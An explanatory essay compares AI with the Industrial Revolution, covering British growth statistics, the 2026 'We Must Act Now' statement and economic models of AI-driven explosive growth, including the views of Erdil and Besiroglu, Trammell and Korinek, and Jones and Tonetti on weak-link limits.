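# Where the Industrial Revolution analogy fails for AI-driven growth

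## What the Industrial Revolution did to growth and why AI is compared with it

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift, between about 1760 and 1850, to machine production and sustained growth in income per person. Economists, officials and people in technology companies often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with it, usually to argue that AI could raise economic growth many times over, or to predict how long that would take. The White House asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI could open a second gap between leading countries and the rest of the world, as industry once did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines AI as transformative if it changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in a far shorter time.

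### What changed in Britain

The Industrial Revolution began with cotton. In the early eighteenth century families spun and wove at home, and one weaver needed four to eight people at spinning wheels to supply the yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1764 let one worker turn eight spindles at once, and later versions had up to 120. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, made stronger yarn and ran on water power, so spinning moved from cottages into mills. Britain imported 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1750, and by 1850 its textile industry used 588 million pounds a year.

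Ironmakers replaced charcoal, made from wood, with coke, made from coal. Coke was cheaper and allowed larger furnaces. Coal also fueled steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt's improved version could eventually turn machinery, so a mill owner could build in a town instead of beside a fast river. Water remained a more important source of power than steam until after the period ended. Factories brought workers and machines together under supervision, and each worker did a small part of the job.

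These inventions changed less of the economy than the list of them suggests. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts textiles, metals and machine-making together at 13.4% of British employment even in 1851, at the end of the period. Farming and most services apart from transport went on much as before.

### The vocabulary of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. Over many years, small differences in the rate therefore lead to very large differences in the result.

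GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and income per person is roughly GDP divided by the population. Confusing the two makes growth during the Industrial Revolution look either faster than it was or much like growth today. Rinehart (2026) points out in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that British GDP grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest years, about the same as the 2.2% that the United States averaged from 2000 to 2025. But the British workforce was growing quickly. Between 1830 and 1860, when Crafts also finds GDP growth of 2.3% a year, output per worker rose by only 0.92% a year.

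Economists explain output by the inputs used to produce it, including land, labor and physical capital. Land includes fields and, in most accounts, the natural resources under them, and its supply is more or less fixed. Labor is the work people do, counted in workers or hours, and it grows only as fast as population and working hours allow. Physical capital consists of produced goods used in production, such as machines, buildings, chips and power plants. Unlike land or labor, capital is an accumulable input, meaning that a society can increase it by investing part of its output.

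Adding more of one input while the others stay fixed brings diminishing returns. A weaver's second loom adds less cloth than the first, and the tenth adds hardly any. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of how well an economy uses its inputs, is output per combined unit of inputs. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting each input's contribution from the growth of output. The remainder includes the effects of better machines and better organization, as well as errors in the data.

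The subtraction is simple arithmetic. Each input's growth rate counts in proportion to the share of national income that the input earns. For 1830 to 1860, Crafts has capital growing by 2.9% a year with a weight of 0.3, labor by 1.3% with a weight of 0.6, and land by 0.1% with a weight of 0.1:

(0.3 × 2.9) + (0.6 × 1.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) + TFP growth = 2.3

TFP growth is therefore 0.64% a year. More than 70% of output growth came from having more capital and workers, and the rest from using them better.

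The same weights show why land mattered so much. Crafts gives land a weight of 0.2 for the late eighteenth century. If those weights hold for large changes, doubling the number of workers and machines on the same land raises output by about 74%, so output per person falls by about 13%. Population growth could therefore cancel out the gains from better techniques, as it had for centuries.

### How fast Britain grew

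An earlier paper, *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019), follows the British economy from 1700 onwards. It measures labor in hours and leaves out land, so its TFP figures differ a little from the one above. All the figures are percentages per year.

| Period | Total output | Physical capital | Hours worked | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
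| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.32 | 1.34 |

Productivity barely grew in the twenty years that included the water frame and Watt's patent. It grew fastest after 1856, after the period most people call the Industrial Revolution. Crafts warns that the estimates of hours are not very reliable, so the small differences between the early rows mean little, but the general pattern has remained through several rounds of better data. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviewed the later research and again found "a gradual acceleration rather than a 'take-off'".

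Writers on AI usually take a longer view and look at income per person. The economist Matt Clancy uses typical figures in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026). British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then began to accelerate, and from 1850 to 1913 it was about 1.02% a year, roughly 15 times the earlier rate.

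The table uses doubling times to compare the two British growth rates with rates of 2% and 20%. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives 2% as the growth rate of income per person in the United States over the last 150 years, and Clancy takes 20% from current claims about AI. The last column shows the effect of each rate over a working life of 40 years.

| Growth per year | Where it comes from | Doubling time | Income after 40 years |
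|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Britain, 1252–1652 | about 1,000 years | 3% higher |
| 1.02% | Britain, 1850–1913 | 68 years | 50% higher |
| 2% | United States, last 150 years | 35 years | 2.2 times as high |
| 20% | claims about AI | about 4 years | about 1,470 times as high |

Medieval growth was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. If an economy grew 20% a year, it would more than double between a child's birth and first day of school. Many authors use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times as fast as in rich countries today, and some set the threshold at 30% a year.

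The size of the British jump depends on the estimated starting growth rate. Halperin uses rounder numbers for the whole of history, with growth rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and then the modern 2%. That is a hundredfold increase by 1870, compared with fifteenfold in Clancy's series. No one measured national income before the modern era, so early growth rates are estimates, and when the starting rate is this close to zero, a small revision changes the multiple enormously. The fifteenfold figure is therefore much less certain than it sounds, although every series shows a large and lasting rise.

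### Two uses of the analogy

People draw two separate conclusions from this history, and often slide from one to the other.

One conclusion is that growth can jump. In 1700 anyone who heard that incomes would one day double every 68 years had centuries of evidence to the contrary, and would have been wrong to rely on it. By the same reasoning, 150 years of steady 2% growth cannot rule out 20%. Halperin describes this as a choice of what to anchor on: the steady modern rate, or the much longer record in which world growth has sped up. Only the occurrence of the jump matters to this argument. Its length is irrelevant. (Clancy reports the argument in order to dispute it, since yearly growth swung far more widely before industry than it does now.)

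The other conclusion is about how long the jump in growth takes. In Clancy's figures, about two centuries separate the end of the slow period from the start of the fast one. Crafts finds that steam had its greatest effect on British productivity in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after Watt's patent. Someone who takes this as a template will expect a slow AI takeoff, in which AI takes decades to go from modest economic effects to transforming the economy, even if the technology is very good.

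A difference between the two cases can undermine one of these conclusions and leave the other intact. If AI reaches its users in a few years because they already own the computers it runs on, the British timetable is a poor guide, but growth can still jump. If growth rose so steeply in Britain largely because the country was escaping a shortage of land that rich countries no longer face, that would weaken the case for another jump of the same size. It would have little bearing on how many years businesses need to reorganize around a new technology.

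### "We Must Act Now"

The most prominent recent use of the comparison is *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement of three short points. Four economists released it on July 13, 2026: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that tests AI models. Korinek was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, where he was leading its work on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

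The signers say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They list large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer it toward complementing people.

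More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, initially signed the warning. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. So did Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whom Lichtenberg describes as the most rigorous skeptic of claims about AI and productivity.

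Acemoglu's signature suggests that signing the document doesn't require expecting explosive growth. Its key verbs are "may" and "could", so even someone who thinks such growth very unlikely can sign it. The signatures are good evidence that many economists want to prepare for a fast transformation, but weak evidence of how likely one is. The Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs tracks twelve indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and on July 1, less than two weeks before the document's release, they showed no decisive evidence of one. Growth in output and productivity remained close to normal. The two indicators with the strongest readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had already been rising for years.

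The statement's signers use the Industrial Revolution to indicate how large the change from AI could be, but reject it as a guide to how long the change will take. Korinek said in the lab's announcement that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The three points include no argument for that difference in speed.

"Larger than the Industrial Revolution" is also imprecise, because it can refer to the total gain in output per worker or to the jump in the growth rate. By Crafts's figures, British output per worker rose by 54% between 1770 and 1850. To match that gain in ten years, output per worker would have to grow by about 4.4% a year, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. At an ordinary 2%, it would take 22 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider rates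 above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but even their baseline of 4–5% comes close to matching the Industrial Revolution's total gain in a decade. If "larger" refers to the jump in the growth rate, a fifteenfold rise from 2% would mean growth of 30% a year.

The comparison also appears in policy arguments. In remarks quoted by Axios, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that the current direction of AI research is a program for displacing people from meaningful work, and that steering it should come first.

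How far the analogy holds depends on six differences. Britain was poor and short of land when its growth accelerated, whereas AI arrives in economies that are already rich and growing. Developers can copy a trained AI model almost for free, unlike an engine, though the factories, chips and power plants behind AI still take time and money to build. Textile machines took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others, while AI might eventually do most kinds of work, so that investment could expand the supply of labor as it does capital. AI may also take over research, and then the pace of invention would no longer depend on the number of human inventors. Many mechanics and mill owners improved Britain's machines piece by piece, but a few very large companies train the most capable AI models. Steam power could spread only as engines, mines and railways were built, while AI spreads over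 networks and devices that people already have.

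## The view that AI will bring a faster acceleration than industry did

Industrial Britain could invest in more looms and engines but not in more workers. The argument that AI will raise growth more than industry did starts from this limit. If AI systems could do people's jobs, a society could use its output to build more workers, as it does to build machines, and growth could jump again in far less time than it took in Britain.

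### Building workers as well as machines

Davidson (2021), of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, used laptops in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* to illustrate how a limited supply of workers restricts the gains from more equipment. A billion excellent laptops, given to the workers who would gain most from them, would raise world output. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them. But if someone could also build AI systems that did whatever a person can do with a laptop, the supply of users would grow along with the supply of laptops.

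The spinning jenny had the same limit. Twice as many jennies still needed twice as many people to turn them, however many spindles each one had. Higher output did once lead indirectly to more workers, because societies with more food raised more children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), the longer study behind that report, dates the end of this link to about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children.

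An obvious objection to this view is that electricity, cars and computers changed daily life but left growth in rich countries at about 2% a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) accept that most new technologies do not speed up growth. They argue that labor is a special case because it is the most important input to production and investment cannot increase it. Computers, for example, gave workers better equipment but did not add workers.

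The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in 2025, start with the extreme case in which machines can do everything that workers do:

output = (A × machines) + (B × workers)

Here A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If each machine builds one, the number of machines doubles annually. If better designs raise A to two, the number triples annually. The workers' part of output does not shrink, but the total grows so much that the labor share falls toward zero.

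Today's economy is far from this case. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers, and Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that it is no higher than one. Output therefore depends on scarce labor even where machines are plentiful. AI would have to raise the elasticity above one for machines to drive growth on their own.

Replacing labor with machines could raise growth about tenfold, even if invention went no faster than now and land stayed scarce. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today that share is about two-thirds, nearly all of it labor, so productivity growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced labor, the share would include only land and natural resources. These now receive less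 than 5% of income, and at 5% the same productivity growth would support output growth of 20%. Crafts gives land a weight of 0.2 in late eighteenth-century Britain, so automating every job there would have supported growth of only 5% with the same 1% productivity growth.

### When ideas get harder to find

So far productivity has grown by itself. In reality societies pay for research, and the same amount of research now buys less progress than it used to. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether growth could still speed up under those conditions. Their first equation is

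Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is total factor productivity, and K is everything that society can build, which after full automation includes AI workers as well as machines. The exponent β determines how much output rises when K grows. Doubling K doubles output if β is 1, but raises it by only 60% if β is 0.68.

The second equation describes research, where I is the effort that goes into it:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ ÷ A^φ

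The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so the higher productivity is, the more effort it takes to raise it by another 1%.

Suppose output rises by 1% and society keeps spending the same shares of it on building and on research. K eventually rises by 1% as well, which adds β% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, and productivity climbs by λ/φ% before the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels out the extra effort. The first 1% increase in output therefore leads to a further increase of (λ/φ + β)%. If that sum is above 1, each round of investment yields more than the one before, and growth accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth dies away unless the population grows.

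For λ/φ, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made for the whole American economy. On that estimate, doubling research effort eventually makes productivity about 25% higher than it would otherwise be. Growth then accelerates whenever β is above 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

| What society can accumulate | β | λ/φ + β | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.30 | 0.62 | dies away without more people |
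| The borderline case | 0.68 | 1.00 | steady |
| Machines and workers, with land at 5% | 0.95 | 1.27 | accelerates |
| Every input | 1.00 | 1.32 | accelerates |

One would expect β to be close to 1 because doubling every factory, office and AI worker ought to double their output. Shortages of things that nobody can copy, such as land, pull β below 1 but leave a wide margin above 0.68. This margin is the best feature of the argument because it already allows for ideas getting much harder to find, so critics have to show something more than that.

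Taken literally, growth that keeps accelerating makes output infinite at some finite date. Nobody expects that, and some other shortage would end the acceleration first. The dispute is over whether that shortage would end it before growth reached 30% a year.

The condition determines whether growth speeds up, but not how soon. Suppose that β is 1 and that doubling the research effort doubles the pace of discovery. The formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix then implies that the growth rate rises by about 18% each time output doubles. An economy that started at 3% annual growth would take about 120 years to reach 30%. A much faster takeoff requires a higher starting growth rate, which depends on how cheaply society can build AI workers.

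Automating research alone would not be enough on these numbers. If production still needs people, output can't grow just by adding machines, and λ/φ alone has to exceed 1, with no contribution from β. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with λ/φ at one-third, automated research raises long-run productivity growth only from a third of the rate of population growth to half of it. They expect a temporary burst of progress, which could hasten the arrival of machines that automate production, and they note that returns may be much higher for research on chips and software.

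### Investing in digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument assumes that productivity stays constant and society invests in AI systems that each do the work of one person, so it requires no new ideas. The economist Robin Hanson worked out a related model in 2001, in which growth rose from 4.3% a year to about 40%.

Output in the 2023 version depends on workers, human or digital, with a weight of 0.7, and on other capital with a weight of 0.3. The fastest long-run growth comes from putting 70% of investment into digital workers and 30% into everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu fit the model to the American economy of 2019, with 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output, and reach the formula

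growth rate = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

where s is the share of output that society saves and c is the cost in dollars of one digital worker.

Erdil and Besiroglu based their estimate of c on the computing power of the human brain. Davidson's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had put this at about 10^15 operations per second, with wide uncertainty, or roughly 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a dollar spent on AI hardware in 2023 bought about 2 × 10^18 operations. Dividing the brain's yearly operations by the operations per dollar gives $15,000 per worker. If society saves 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country, growth is 1,262 × 0.2 ÷ 838, or just over 30% a year.

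The 2023 price is now out of date. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years. If that rate holds through the end of 2026, a digital worker would then cost about $6,500. The table applies their formula to both prices with savings of 20%. It also includes Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations per second.

| Hardware price | Cost per worker, brain at 10^15 | Growth per year | Cost per worker, brain at 10^16 | Growth per year |
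|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | $150,000 | 6% |
| End of 2026, extrapolated | $6,500 | 54% | $65,000 | 11% |

The second row is a projection from an old trend, not a market price. That trend may have broken, since a 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning discussed a rise in prices, after earlier declines, for Nvidia's H100, the chip behind the 2023 estimate. If computing costs the same as in 2023, the first row still applies.

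The original calculation also seems to contain a slip that makes growth look faster. It assumes that an H100 costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity and runs for three years. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the chip's output over all three years by the $60,000, so their $15,000 is the price of one year of a digital worker's time. The growth formula should use the price of adding a worker who stays, which is about $37,500 on the same assumptions.

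The formula also leaves out wear, although chips that last three years need constant replacement. According to a footnote in the paper, wear of 30% a year would double the necessary savings rate to 40%. With both corrections, an economy would have to save about 76% of its output to grow by 30% a year at 2023 prices, and about 42% at the extrapolated price for 2026. No country could save 76%, but some East Asian countries have saved close to 42%.

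Cheaper AI could make up for all of this. A tenfold fall in the cost of a digital worker would make growth about five times as fast, before accounting for wear. Better software alone might achieve that in a few years, since Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. Developers can also train a system once, pick the best version and copy it, so training adds little to the cost of each worker. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need much more computing than a brain does. They also leave out robots, and adding a $100,000 robot for every $15,000 digital worker would cut growth in the original example from 30% to about 7%.

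The example is therefore best read as a test of how cheap digital workers have to be to multiply faster than any human workforce has. The threshold is somewhere between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of thousands. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software were as efficient as the brain. That computing capacity had been doubling every ten months. At the same pace, the number of virtual researchers would reach 180 million, the size of the American workforce in the model, in about three and a half years.

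MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a similar crossover in research. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing over 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They argue that once the two are about equal, research effort would grow fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Their estimate covers thinking but not physical work, so it supports the argument about research better than the one about production.

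It is also unclear who would use the extra output. Doubling the world's population would roughly double output, but nobody would be richer, because twice as many people would share it. Digital workers consume nothing in this model, so the same number of people would have to use all the extra goods. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this would make explosive growth harder if AI didn't also speed up invention. But they point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its GDP many times, without any new technology.

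### Assumptions and doubts

Nearly all of this argument assumes that AI can take over entire jobs. Davidson's list of what AI would have to do includes cutting-edge science, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. A system that does 90% of a job and leaves the rest to a person does not count as a digital worker in the model.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people still do a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They assume the automated tasks use practically no resources, so society can put everything else into the remaining tenth. Output rises a hundredfold and then stops rising. If that takes 17 years, growth averages about 30% a year, but if it takes 50 years, growth stays below 10%. They regard this argument as weaker than their others because delays of that length are possible.

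People also have to be willing to invest. In the model, an economy the size of America's, about $29 trillion in 2024, saves 20% of its output and puts roughly $4 trillion a year into digital workers. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects total capital spending on AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. That is enormous for a technology that doesn't yet replace most workers, but less per year than one country spends in the model. When Erdil and Besiroglu add construction delays of a few years between saving and building, the growth rate falls only slightly.

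Governments could stop the process by limiting the training of large models, barring AI from courts and hospitals, or using copyright law to keep data from developers. The chips take up so much space and power that governments could enforce such rules for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely (a 10% to 33% chance) to prevent explosive growth. Restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while the rewards for breaking them grew and the cost of training fell.

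Proponents of this view cite Britain's bans on skilled workers emigrating and manufacturers exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, workers left illegally and people smuggled out machines and blueprints, until Parliament gave up. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a profitable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether countries can limit a technology at home, since Britain never tried to stop its own mills from using the machines.

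A more basic doubt is that economists built these models to explain economies that grow by about 2% a year and in which workers earn a fairly constant share of income. Explosive growth lies far outside that range. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one of two reasons not to put high confidence in their estimate. The other is that they find several counterarguments credible but not decisive. Current data cannot settle the matter either. Trammell and Korinek see no sign yet that machines have become good substitutes for labor in general or that growth is rising. They add that if the automation of research sets off the change, economic statistics may give almost no warning. This possibility also makes the theory hard to refute in advance.

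Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all human tasks, which on their scale means between 33% and 66%. They examine nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, but the small risks add up. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. They argue that the chance is higher because the objections tend to fail together, since AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others.

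### How soon

People who accept this whole argument can still disagree by decades about when it will matter. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time by a probability of over one-third that explosive growth would follow. Someone who now considers human-level AI this century almost certain, but keeps his second probability, would put the chance of explosive growth at about one in three.

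Erdil has been among the more cautious on timing. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu expected AI to take another three decades to match people across the board, even though they were founding a company, Mechanize, to automate all work. By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave that forecast in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

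Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about whether AI could improve itself fast enough, on a fixed stock of chips and data, to make ten years of progress in perhaps six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. (Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as about 20% for AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029.) Erdil's doubts are consistent with his work on growth, in which digital workers multiply because society builds more chips to run them. That can happen without a sudden leap in software.

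Patel also expects advanced AI sooner than he used to. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as soon as 2027. He changed his mind over about three months in the second half of 2026 because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel believes AI research will go the same way, because it also involves well-defined problems where persistence helps and a computer can check the results.

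That is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, but explosive growth requires much more. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed with critics in late November that current models' poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and called it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could already take over all office work. AI is further behind in physical work. Erdil predicts that robots in 2027 will be able to fold laundry and do other simple tasks at roughly human speed.

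## The view that work only people can do will hold growth down

AI may take over office work years before it can look after a patient or rewire a house. Some work would then be very cheap, while other work would cost as much as ever. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links" and argues that they limit total output however good machines become at everything else. He still expects AI to speed up growth, possibly by a lot, but over decades.

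### Two centuries of automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with inventions like the spinning jenny. If they are right, the steadiness of modern growth is hard to explain. An early model by the economist Joseph Zeira implies much the same rule as Trammell and Korinek's: growth rises with the share of income that goes to machines, and every newly automated task raises that share. But American growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, and the machines' share of income hardly changed for most of the twentieth century.

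Aghion and his coauthors explain this with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, so people spend more of their income on things still expensive, including many services. In the end, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found the same pattern in computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from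 research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely, and a firm makes the switch as soon as the machine is cheaper. But one task is a poor substitute for another. A hospital that can process unlimited paperwork still needs nurses. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, and remains so even if machines take over every task one by one.

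Jones and Tonetti set this elasticity at 0.3. They cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily machines replace workers overall, but treat them as upper limits because the estimates also reflect tasks moving from people to machines.

The arithmetic is easiest at 0.5, where the production function becomes

1 ÷ Y = (a₁ ÷ Y₁) + (a₂ ÷ Y₂) + …

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and a₁ and a₂ are weights for how much each task matters. Each term's share of the total is also that task's share of costs. If machines can do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. Suppose they made up a share s of all costs. Only 1 − s of the right-hand side remains, so

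new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

The same limit applies to a courier who spends 60% of each delivery driving and 40% carrying parcels upstairs. If driving became instant, the courier could make at most 2.5 times as many deliveries.

For any elasticity σ below one, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). The table shows this factor for several sets of tasks.

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
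|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A broader set of tasks | 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work. Making all cognitive work free would raise output by half with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than a fifth with their preferred 0.3 (they print 18%, but their formula gives 19%). Automating tasks that make up 60% of costs would require machines to do much physical work too.

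These are one-time gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A 2.5-fold increase spread over ten years adds 9.6% a year, which is close to explosive growth. Over 20 years it adds 4.7% a year, and over 40 years 2.3%. Weak links limit the total gain, but the speed and breadth of automation determine how fast the economy grows before it reaches that limit.

The formula also assumes that people whose tasks are automated do nothing else, whereas in reality many of them would find other work. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, which is why they found a hundredfold gain with a tenth of tasks left to people, while 1 ÷ (1 − s) gives only tenfold. If all the workers and equipment that AI released were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be the square of the one in the table. Infinite software would then add about 4%, and automating 60%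 of costs would multiply output by 6.25, or about 20% a year over a decade. It takes time for a programmer to retrain as an electrician, so the squared figure is an upper limit, but the well-known 2% for infinite software is closer to a lower limit.

### Simulating the next fifty years

To estimate how quickly automation might spread, Jones and Tonetti first looked at how it had raised growth in the past. Switching a task to a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would. In American business since 1950, they estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. Machines accounted for about 35% of income, so their faster improvement added roughly 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Total productivity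 growth was 1.2%, so the combined contribution of people and everything else was slightly negative.

If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that better machines would have added little to growth.

The simulations add research. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks. As output rises, society can spend more on research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, and they simulate it at two speeds.

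In the slower simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. Firms start by automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating half the tasks that people still do would take about 40 years. The flywheel speeds this up, but only slightly at first.

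In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, nobody takes the infinity literally. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy isn't on this path yet.

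Jones and Tonetti also try a version in which machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include teaching kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a bad night. But in the slower simulation, the paths with permanent human work and with full automation look the same for about 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which path the economy was on.

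Even in the slower simulation, growth climbs to 19% a year in the very long run if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The feedback from ideas to output and back has a strength of 0.95 here, and growth would run away if that strength passed 1, as with the sum in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. A small error in the inputs could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant future, but would barely change it for the next few decades.

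### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, to list at least 100 tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period and to estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given date. The answers imply an automated share of 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023 for American business as a whole. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find the margin of error.

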